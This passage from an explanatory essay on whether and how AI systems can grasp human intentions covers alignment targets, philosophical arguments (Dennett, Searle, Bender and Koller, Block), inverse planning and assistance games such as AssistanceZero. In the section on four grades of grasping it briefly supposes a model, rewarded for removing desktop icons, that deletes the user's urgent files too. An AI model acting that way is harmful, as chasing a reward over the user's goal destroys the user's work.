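| Expressed intentions | what the user intends it to do | deletes the photographs and other clutter but keeps the thesis |
| Revealed preferences | what the user's behaviour shows they prefer | keeps the photographs, because the user has restored them after every earlier clear-out |
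| Informed preferences | what the user would want if rational and informed | keeps the receipts |
| Interests | what is objectively best for the user | keeps the hospital letter and reminds the user about it |
| Values | what it morally ought to do | keeps the tenant's records, although losing them would save the user money |

Gabriel finds problems with every option. An AI system may take instructions too literally. Intentions may be misinformed or harmful. Revealed preferences include addictions and malice, and people with few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve. A well-informed, rational person can still want to hurt someone, and theft may be in a person's interest even though they have no right to steal. Gabriel favours principles based on values, which could leave people free to direct an AI system within moral limits, but then someone must decide whose values to use.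 *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) also objects that Gabriel defines values too vaguely for developers to apply.

Developers may choose between these targets without realising it. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a system that learns its rewards from what people do is following revealed preferences, while one that also tries to correct for people's biases comes closer to informed preferences. Neither is quite the same as following intentions. People sometimes make resolutions because they don't like the preferences their behaviour reveals. In the example, the user's past behaviour suggests keeping the photographs, but this time they have resolved to delete them.

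Only the second row of the table is about what the user intends. An assistant that keeps the receipts may be doing the user a favour, but we should not conclude that it understood the request better than one that deletes them, or that deleting them shows a failure to understand. The assistant should probably mention the tax office and let the user decide.

### When there is no single intention to find

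Unlike the users discussed so far, people often have no definite intention to discover. Someone who asks for a tidier desktop may never have thought about the old photographs. Gabriel mentions in a footnote that if intentions belong to partial plans, as Bratman holds, they may give an AI system working at speed only incomplete guidance on some of the choices it faces. Such a user has decided that the desktop should be tidy but not what should happen to the photographs, so no amount of data about the user would reveal what they intend for them.

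There may be no single fact about what the user would say if asked, because the answer may depend on how the assistant asks. "Shall I remove these 300 old photographs?" and "Do you want to lose your pictures from 2019?" might get different replies from the same person. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, which suggests that the question may prompt the user to form a view instead of report one. Similarly, Grice wrote that when philosophers are asked to explain an unclear passage in their own work, their answer is not based on what they remember but is "more like a decision". An assistant that asks about the photographs is therefore inviting the user to finish the plan.

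A false belief creates a different problem, because the intention is definite. Suppose the user tells the assistant to delete a folder named "old drafts", believing that it holds only spare copies, when it contains the only copy of chapter four. The user intends both to delete the folder and to finish the thesis. These intentions are consistent given what the user believes, but they can't both succeed as planned. An assistant that noticed the chapter and deleted the folder anyway would carry out one intention and undermine the other. It should tell the user about the chapter, since the mistake is about the folder's contents and the user can easily correct it.

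A false belief can also make an outcome look intended when it was not. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss an old example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

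Requests from groups are harder still. If three colleagues who share a computer jointly ask an assistant to clean up the desktop, one may want to free up space, another may want folders, and the third may use the desktop as a to-do list and want only the finished items gone. The assistant might identify all three intentions correctly and still not know what to do. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that alignment research has tended to focus on a single human operator. With several people, the task becomes partly political, and Gabriel argues that the main challenge is to find a fair way of choosing principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept.

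If the colleagues had voted and agreed on folders, the group would have a plan for the assistant to find, and even the member who lost the vote might be committed to it. Without an agreement, an assistant that follows one colleague's wishes takes that person's side, however well it understands them.

An assistant's reading of an intention can therefore match a fact only as far as the people involved have settled what they want. Where they haven't, the correct answer is that the matter is open, and a confident guess is mistaken even if the user is later happy with it. This makes AI systems harder to test. A researcher who writes down one correct answer for every request will reward a system that guesses over one that recognises that the user hasn't decided. Asking users afterwards what they meant doesn't fully solve the problem, because some will be deciding as they answer.

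## What would count as grasping an intention

Some intentions are definite, like that of the user who uses the desktop as a to-do list. Suppose this user drags the finished files from the right of the screen to the bin every Friday. People who disagree about whether an AI system could grasp this intention often mean different things by "grasp". The word covers at least four levels of achievement, and each needs its own test.

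| Grade | What the system does | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Foresees the person's next act | Hide the next act, then compare it with the system's forecast |
| Attribution | Names the person's goal in new circumstances | Change the circumstances so that the same goal calls for a different act |
| Representation | Carries the goal in an internal state that affects its output | Find the state, change it, and check that the output changes to match |
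| Guidance | Lets the goal direct its own actions | Let the system act, vary the person's goal, and make some other course easier or better rewarded |

A program that had recorded what the user did on enough Fridays could use only the files' positions on the screen to predict which ones the user would delete, and so pass the test for prediction. But if the user started keeping the finished files on a second screen, the program would still predict deletions from the old position, and it would fail the test for attribution.

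If people thought of every such change and wrote down the user's goal in each case, the resulting enormous list would always contain the right answer. It would pass the test for attribution but fail the test for representation, because nothing in it would stand for the user's goal.

A language model continuing a user's diary might represent the user's goal internally and write a convincing entry about clearing out finished work. If its developers then connected it to the desktop and rewarded it for removing icons, and it deleted the urgent files too, it would fail the test for guidance. A con artist who knows exactly what a victim is saving for also fails this test, but we would still say that the con artist understands the victim's intention. Guidance therefore goes beyond what "grasp" ordinarily means, but a user who hands over their files needs it. The test has to vary the goal to catch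 an agent that archives everything whatever the goal is.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *True Believers* (1981) that something has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by supposing that it does. He called this method the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. We can also predict behaviour from the laws of physics (the physical stance) or by assuming that something, such as an alarm clock, will work as designed (the design stance).

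One could apply the intentional stance to anything, for example by saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excluded the lectern because we already know it will stay put, so attributing a belief and a desire to it doesn't help us predict what it will do.

He also described how a perfect predictor could miss an intention. In his example, Martians know enough physics to calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. If they don't see that he could have placed the same order with quite different movements, and with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern in human behaviour. They pass the test for prediction but fail the test for attribution. A system also need not master prediction before attribution, since someone who knows what a politician wants may foresee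 which side the politician will take but not the exact words of the next speech.

Dennett's account concerns what it takes to have beliefs and goals, not what it takes to recognise another person's. But we can apply it to an assistant by asking whether we predict its behaviour better if we suppose it believes the user wants only the finished files gone. That supposition would be useful if the assistant followed those files to the second screen, left the urgent ones alone, and asked about a file in the middle. On this account, the assistant must attribute an intention to the user and be guided by it, and we judge both by its behaviour. According to the abstract of *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), any system that passes this test counts, "whatever its innards".

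In practice the requirement still constrains what is inside the system. The same device that works as a thermostat could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so hardly anything about it ties its supposed belief that the room is cold to a room. Dennett imagined giving it a kind of eye, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel. Each addition makes its internal states harder to interpret as being about something else, until they could hardly be about anything except heat in that room.

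### Causal models, consciousness and shared life

Many cognitive scientists want to examine a system's internal computation directly. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish three things people may mean when they say that a language model has a theory of mind. The weakest claim is that its answers match people's. A stronger claim is that it reaches them by the same computation people use. The strongest adds that this computation is a theory, meaning a model of how mental states cause actions, which the system inverts to infer the mental state behind an action.

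The mirror test illustrates the gap between a system's answers and the computation that produces them. An experimenter marks a child's forehead with a red dot and puts the child in front of a mirror. A child who then touches their own forehead has presumably recognised the reflection. But an engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass the test without recognising anything.

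*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) requires a particularly well-organised kind of representation, a causal model that is coherent, abstract and consistent. The computation doesn't have to resemble a human one. GPT-4o fell short of this standard. Such a model combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically, and works equally well in situations that differ only on the surface. Its inferences from actions also agree with its predictions of actions. For example, if an assistant expects the user to bin only finished files, then when it sees the user bin a file, it should infer that the file was finished.

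Some philosophers would not accept even that. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules in a library of books. The answers are good, but Searle argued that there is no understanding anywhere in the room. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents this as the classic argument, alongside evidence that models can read between the lines, for example by inferring that a colleague praised only for punctuality may not be highly regarded. Other philosophers hold that a mental state can be about something only if it involves conscious experience. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mostly leave such theories aside because it is hard to say whether an AI system could meet their requirements.

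Another view, associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that understanding people depends on sharing a form of life with them. A labourer knows what a builder means by shouting "Slab!" because they work on the building together. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) cites related experiments in which toddlers learned a word from someone attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. An agent might pass all four tests during an afternoon's work and still not share a life with anyone, though it would be harder to say this of an agent that had worked with the same people for years.

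### The octopus

Bender and Koller also gave the best-known argument that systems that learn patterns from text cannot grasp intention. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intentions that people can use them to evoke. To understand an expression is to recover the intention from it, which is close to what the table above calls attribution. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

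1. A language model learns from form alone, meaning text without anything that the text is about.
2. Form does not contain communicative intention, which concerns things outside language.
3. Therefore a language model cannot learn to recover communicative intentions.

They illustrated this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

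The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that in reply to similar words. A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies the reply's meaning. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a stick or a bear is.

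When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a similar request for help with a bear, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots answer such requests far better. That alone does not refute the argument, since Bender and Koller allowed that a model might score well without understanding, and held that no amount of text would be enough to produce understanding.

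Bender and Koller's discussion of programming shows where the second premise is weak. They argued that a model trained only on Java code, with no record of what the programs do, could not learn to run one. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. They accepted that a learner might get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them, in which case it would have more than form to learn from.

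Ordinary text sometimes records what people meant by their requests. For example, someone on a help forum asks how to tidy a desktop, receives an answer, and replies, "No, I still need those, I only wanted the finished ones gone." Experiments could test whether a model needs a special mechanism to use this information.

### Inferring the writer

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) accepts that a language model never observes a writer's intentions, but argues that it can infer them because doing so helps it predict the text. On this view, the form of a text provides evidence of the writer's intentions even if it does not contain them.

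To demonstrate this, Andreas built a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each made of ten statements. A third of the writers believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text, without labels showing who wrote each article. After the network had processed five statements, a simple classifier could identify the type of writer from its internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for the first type of writer, it generated that writer's statements 89% of the time. The network therefore met the test for representation, but only for one very simple fact about the writer.

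Andreas found the same pattern in earlier work on real text. Researchers had trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One of its units came to track whether the reviewer's view was positive or negative, with 92% accuracy on film reviews. The researchers could make the network write favourable or hostile reviews by fixing that unit at a high or low value.

These results weaken the second premise considerably, but Andreas limits what they show. The encyclopedia network's articles contradict one another, so it is not an agent with intentions of its own. The studies also found only "narrow slices" of belief and intention, useful for particular tasks.

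A defender of Bender and Koller could add that the network has only sorted text into kinds, and that nothing in it connects the word "elephant" to elephants. This objection is stronger for elephants than for praise, because people carry out an intention to praise a product largely in words. The purpose of a to-do list falls in between, because it concerns both files and the work they stand for.

Some philosophers answer the elephant objection by arguing that internal states can represent things in the world by sharing their structure. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines this proposal. Colour is a good test case. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a language model sixty colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from another part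 of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. The researchers then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model could not have memorised these pairs, yet it scored 36%, compared with 13% when the names were shuffled at random. It had apparently learned from text how colours relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to apply this to the rotated colours.

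*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites work that matched language models' representations of words to vision models' representations of images closely enough to retrieve the right visual concept from text. This suggests that text preserves much of the structure of what people write about, though a representation can have the right structure without identifying the things it represents. Whether that structure is enough for meaning depends on the theory of meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the representations of text-based models are meaningless if meaning is only reference to things in the world, but may have meaning if it also includes what Gottlob Frege called sense, which is roughly the way an expression presents what it refers to.

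### Training on more than text

The first premise is no longer true of the leading models, because developers now also train them on images, on the results of actions such as running code, and on people's judgements of their answers. Bender and Koller said that their argument did not apply to systems trained on such additional data, and that these systems might learn meaning "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data".

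That condition still matters because a photograph of a tidy desktop doesn't show why its owner wanted it tidy, and a rater's preference doesn't show what a particular user meant.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models cannot interpret communicative intentions because they learn from purely textual data. That premise is old, and it is a weak basis for a conclusion about the systems behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which the paper names. The paper's separate objection, that models lack the attitudes that would give their own words meaning, does not depend only on the kind of data they learn from.

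*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the opposite view by distinguishing what words mean from what a speaker means by them. In its example, a doctor means to text their child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but accidentally sends it to a nurse. The nurse understands the words but not what the doctor meant by them. So even if a chatbot's sentences are meaningful, the chatbot may not grasp its user's intention.

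The nurse lacked context, and Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, calculate how much that can matter. They split a listener's uncertainty about the intended meaning into two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

Here M is the meaning, U the utterance and C the context, which includes any earlier conversation. The left side is the listener's uncertainty about the meaning given only the utterance. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty that remains when the listener also has the context, and the second is the amount by which the context reduces it.

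Suppose "clean up my desktop" could mean any of four things with equal probability. The uncertainty is then two bits, and a listener who has only the words can expect to be right at most a quarter of the time. If looking at the desktop rules out two of the four meanings, the context has provided one bit of information and one bit of uncertainty remains.

Cheng and Cotterell tested their limit on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. A fifth of the lines omit a pronoun that viewers can usually work out from the scene. A listener given only the line, without the scene, should identify the pronoun at most about 94% of the time. A crude method that copied any pronoun in the line and otherwise guessed "I" scored 85%. None of the six models they tested did much better, including three trained partly on images.

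A person reading the same isolated lines would face the same limit. Training on images did not remove it, because the models still could not see the scene. An agent that can see the desktop and read the earlier conversation has more information to work with.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave a reason to doubt that naming the right goal in every conversation would be enough to count as grasping intentions. He imagined programmers storing in a machine every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour, with one side giving the replies his Aunt Bertha might give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that start with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. After the person's next sentence, it searches again for conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

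Block's machine would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, and could presumably tell what somebody wanted done with their desktop. But Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it exhibited was that of its programmers. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he called psychologism. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), many courses on the philosophy of AI start from this view. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

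Nobody could build the full table. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that even conversations of 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, would need 10^400 entries. Block answered such objections by saying that his argument required only that the machine be logically possible. The table's size is still useful evidence about real language models. None of them could store it, so they must be using a more compact method.

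The compact method might still be unimpressive. Block suggested a hybrid that combined a few stored conversations with a set of tricks like those of a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program picked out the word "father" and produced a question about what else he brought to mind.

New cases can help to distinguish such a hybrid from a system that infers. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. *Representation in large language models* reports that when the researchers withheld a quarter of the possible game tree from training, 99.98% of the network's moves were still legal in tests that included the missing part. A table of memorised games could not do this. An equivalent experiment for intention would remove every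 mention of desktops used as to-do lists from the training text, then test whether the model could work out the purpose of a user who arranged a desktop this way. This would be feasible with a small research model, but outsiders rarely know what a commercial model's training text contained.

Changing the system's internal state provides stronger evidence. In Block's machine, changing one entry changes one reply. If a system carries the user's goal in an internal state, changing that state should alter its behaviour across many conversations, each time in a way that suits the new goal. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that reading the state is not enough, because a probe (a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's activations) might itself compute the Othello board from a record of the moves, even if the network never used the board's layout.

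### What experiments can settle

Experiments can settle whether a system predicts people's actions and attributes intentions to them well over a given range of people and situations, as long as the tests allow for people who haven't made up their minds. They can also settle whether a user's intentions guide what the system does over a given range, by letting it act when serving the user is not the easiest or best-rewarded course. Goldstein and Levinstein thought the evidence that language models represent the world was quite strong, but they left open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for us to credit them with beliefs and desires.

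Whether an internal state represents a goal is partly a matter of definition. Experiments can show that the state carries information about the goal and affects the output, but people must decide how much it has to affect to count as a representation. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets but not the ink, because only the information about the streets helps its owner get around. By that standard, a state that tracked the user's purpose in one kind of sentence and had no effect elsewhere would hardly count as representing that purpose.

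No experiment of this kind could settle the matter for someone who agrees with Searle, since the Chinese Room is defined as giving all the right answers. People who think that understanding requires consciousness could also accept every result and still deny that the system understands. We can partly test the idea of a shared form of life by observing whether a system takes part in people's work and whether the system and the people correct one another. But this would not tell us whether understanding consists of taking part or whether taking part is just how people usually come to understand.

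## Working out a goal from what a person does

An agent watches a user drag three old screenshots to the bin. The user may be getting rid of screenshots, of everything old, or of whatever takes up the most space. If the user then skips a recent screenshot, the first explanation becomes less likely, because someone clearing out screenshots would probably have binned that one too. Inverse planning, a formal version of this reasoning, infers a person's goal by finding the one that would best explain the observed actions.

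### Inverse planning

The method is set out in Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), *Action understanding as inverse planning*. An observer first gives each possible goal a prior, which is its probability before the person has done anything. The observer then works out how likely someone with each goal would be to act as this person did. Finally, Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

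The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two numbers for each goal and rescales the results to add up to 1. The file recogniser described earlier used the same rule, but it relied on counts of how often needed and unused files go unopened. Inverse planning replaces those counts with a model of how people plan. Someone who wants to reach a door will probably take a short route to it, and the observer can work out that route even in a building where no one's movements have been recorded.

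People don't always take the best route, so the model makes good actions likely but not certain:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value is how much the action helps achieve the goal, and β measures how reliably the person acts on the goal. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β rises, they choose the best action more consistently.

An office worker stands in a corridor, with the kitchen to the left and the exit to the right. Before the worker moves, both goals are equally likely. A step towards the worker's goal is worth 1 and a step away from it is worth 0. Someone who wants the kitchen therefore steps left with probability exp(β)/(exp(β) + 1), and someone who wants the exit steps left with probability 1/(exp(β) + 1). Each step left multiplies the odds that the worker wants the kitchen by the ratio of these probabilities, exp(β), so two steps left multiply the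 odds by exp(2β).

If β is 2, which describes a purposeful worker, the odds after two steps are about 55 to 1, and the probability that the worker wants the kitchen is 0.98. If β is 0.5, which describes a more erratic worker, the odds are only 2.7 to 1 and the probability is 0.73.

The prior matters too. At the end of the workday, a worker in the corridor might be nine times as likely to be heading for the exit as for the kitchen. After two steps left, the probability that the worker is heading for the kitchen would then be 0.86 if β is 2, but only 0.23 if β is 0.5. An observer who knew the time and thought the worker erratic should still consider the exit more likely.

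Inverse planning can also predict what the person will do next. It works out what the person would do under each possible goal and weights each prediction by the probability of that goal. Prediction is the lowest of the four grades of grasping an intention, and inverse planning reaches it by first attributing goals to the person. If a cleaner closes the left side of the corridor, the observer can expect that a worker who wants to reach the kitchen will look for another way round.

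### Comparing the method with people's judgements

To find out whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers short animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three letters. They told the volunteers that the dots were intelligent aliens. Each animation paused before the dot arrived, and the volunteers rated how likely each letter was to be its goal.

In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a short cut to letter B. When the dot went round the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B to be its goal, even if its latest move fitted both equally well. Inverse planning gives the same answer, because a dot heading for B would probably have gone through the gap.

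The best version of the model allowed the goal to change along the way, and its probabilities correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings. The correlation was 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal, but 0.96 for a crude rule based only on the dot's last move. Most of the paths were easy to interpret, so the rule went badly wrong only in the few cases where earlier moves mattered, such as the detour round the wall. Without such cases, a test of goal inference will hardly distinguish an observer who reasons about goals from one who follows the latest movement.

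The results also show that an observer can explain the same movement as erratic behaviour or as a change of goal. The fixed-goal version fitted people's ratings best with β at 0.5, meaning that the dots pursued a single goal erratically. The version with changing goals fitted best with β at 2, meaning that they pursued their goals fairly reliably. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who suddenly turns round in the street and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, or have changed her mind, or have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand.

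These experiments measured agreement with human observers, not success in discovering what a real person intended. The observers also knew that the goal was one of three letters. An assistant has no such list when a user starts moving files, and the user's real goal may be one that the assistant's designers never thought of.

### From goals to rewards

Many intentions also involve trade-offs that a single destination can't capture. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer a whole reward function, a rule that gives a value to each situation or action. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem in 2000 as using measurements of someone's behaviour over time to determine the reward function they are optimising.

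Suppose the user in the earlier file-sorting example keeps a file that they think has only a 10% chance of being needed. If they are choosing well, they must consider losing a needed file at least nine times as bad as keeping an unused one. An assistant that saw the choice and knew the user's estimate could infer this without asking.

But losing the file might be ten times as bad or a thousand times as bad, and the person would make the same choice. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Early algorithms used a rule of thumb to choose among them, favouring one that made the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by a wide margin.

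Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward doesn't change anyone's choices. Watching the user in more situations can remove much of the rest. If the user also keeps files with a 1% chance of being needed, losing a needed file must be at least 99 times as bad as keeping an unneeded one. This inference works only if the user chooses well, and without that assumption a different ambiguity appears.

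### Behaviour that fits opposite goals

The formula for the corridor also allows β to be negative, which would describe someone who tends to choose the worst action for their goal. If β is −2, the probability that the worker wants the kitchen falls to 0.02 after two steps left, so the observer should be almost sure that the worker wants the exit.

This sounds absurd, but we can't rule it out from the worker's steps alone. A worker will step left 88% of the time if they want the kitchen and β is 2, or if they want the exit and β is −2. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the behaviour will be the same in both cases.

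Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the rewards into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from those rewards. So even an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation could not work out from that alone what the person wanted.

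A more familiar case is a user who opens their thesis every evening, reads a page and closes it again. They may want to finish it but struggle to make themselves write, or they may not much want to finish it and be doing what they prefer. An assistant that blocked distracting websites would help the user in the first case and annoy them in the second.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann found that this principle doesn't solve the problem when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. Reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program, so the explanation in which people want the opposite of what they seem to want is about as simple as the sensible one.

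Other bad explanations may be simpler still. One is that the person values nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that the person always wants to do exactly what they are doing, so they never make a mistake. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to separate wants from errors, which takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation would have to include how much of each price was a mistake and why the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine.

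Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes the sensible explanation more complicated than the bad ones, but they don't prove it. The argument about reversed goals doesn't depend on that step, but it assumes a reasonable programming language in which reversing something takes few symbols.

### Adding assumptions or evidence

The usual reply is to assume that people are at least roughly rational. If β has to be positive, the worker who steps left twice probably wants the kitchen. This assumption is reasonable for someone walking down a corridor but less so for the procrastinator. The formula treats mistakes as random and therefore likely to cancel out, so someone who makes the same mistake every evening will appear to prefer the result.

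Some researchers have therefore built particular biases into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier work that inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and giving too much weight to immediate rewards. This should help with the procrastinator if the designers have thought of the right bias. The designers also have to make the difficult judgement of what counts as a bias themselves, rather than inferring it from the data.

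Another reply is to look for evidence inside the person or system. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player with a very strong hand must decide whether to call or fold. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he will probably win.

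The two goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could read the procedure she followed, we would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called because those chances were good or poor. We could do this only if we knew what the parts of the procedure stood for.

Asking people what they want is the obvious remedy and usually a good one, but their answers are also behaviour. A person whose planner reversed everything would give the wrong answer too. We ignore this because we assume that people mostly try to tell the truth about what they want, which is another assumption about how their wants produce their behaviour.

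The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Yet people often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone.

The result gives good reason not to expect a machine to discover intentions from data on behaviour alone, however much it collects, without assumptions about what the behaviour means. It gives little reason to think that only people can grasp intentions, because designers can supply those assumptions explicitly, and a language model may acquire many of them from text in which people explain and excuse one another's actions. The model may also acquire those people's prejudices.

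### Acting while unsure of the goal

A machine can correctly infer what someone wants and still not know what it should do about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns from a person's morning behaviour that the person wants coffee. The robot should then help the person get coffee, rather than want coffee itself.

They also saw a problem with watching passively. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were learning from them. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and let it ask what the buttons do.

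Their solution was to treat the interaction as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The person and the machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as the person acts. Because the shared reward depends on what the person wants, both can do better when the person helps the machine learn what that is.

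In one of their examples, a person needs paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, in any combination, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person likes paperclips slightly more. Someone acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expected people to act as if alone would conclude that θ was between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, and would make 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to the person, whereas fifty of each would have been worth 50.

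The person can do better by making one of each. They lose 0.04 immediately, but gain 3.2 if the robot recognises this as a signal of nearly equal preferences, because it will then make 50 of each. The action that best shows what the person wants is therefore different from the one that gets them the most immediately. A robot that read the signal as an ordinary attempt to make office supplies would still draw roughly the right conclusion here, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, demonstrating a task expertly need not be the best way to teach it.

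Assistance games are hard to solve because the machine has to plan for every reward function the person might have. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, greatly reduced the computation by exploiting the person's knowledge of their own reward function. Their method also dropped the assumption that the person acts perfectly rationally. It could solve larger games, in which the person taught the robot and the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

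The framework still assumes that the person knows what they want and that this stays fixed throughout the game. It suits a user who has a definite system for their desktop, but works less well for one who hasn't decided what to do with the old photographs, because then there is no correct value of θ to find.

### A helper in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had mostly tried assistance games on toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10^400 possible goals in an environment based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person built a house from a plan that the assistant couldn't see. The assistant could also place and break blocks, and both players gained a point for each correct change and lost a point for each incorrect one.

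With a standard model-free method, the assistant learned what to do directly from the points. Most of its early attempts were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even with several improvements, it completed only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. In tests on new houses with a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158.

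Laidlaw and colleagues then tested AssistanceZero with real people. Each person built the same house once for practice and then under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale, people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

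The assistant's most interesting behaviour was its response to corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high. The person broke one block, and the assistant broke the others at that height. Copying the person's last action would not explain this, because the assistant had to treat one broken block as evidence about the whole wall. Acting on that conclusion is a modest case of guidance, the highest of the four grades.

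Training the assistant required a simulated person, and assuming that this person was rational worked poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two simulated builders that had learned to score as many points as possible, one of which approximated the exp(β × value) rule. Both were bad at predicting what real people did next. After three minutes they had finished about 80% of the house, while real people had finished 25%. The simulation that worked best combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded games, and it had finished 26% by the same point.

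This is a warning for inverse planning generally, because even people with an exact plan in front of them didn't act much like efficient planners. The exact plan also made the assistant's task easier than most real ones. The researchers had chosen the house, so every block had a right answer, whereas someone designing their own house might change their mind about the walls after seeing them. The assistant had also trained on other houses from the same collection.

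### Combining language models with inverse planning

Inverse planning needs someone to list the possible goals and describe how the world works. Language models can propose plausible goals for almost any situation, but they may reason badly about which goal the evidence supports. Several groups therefore combined language models with inverse planning in 2025.

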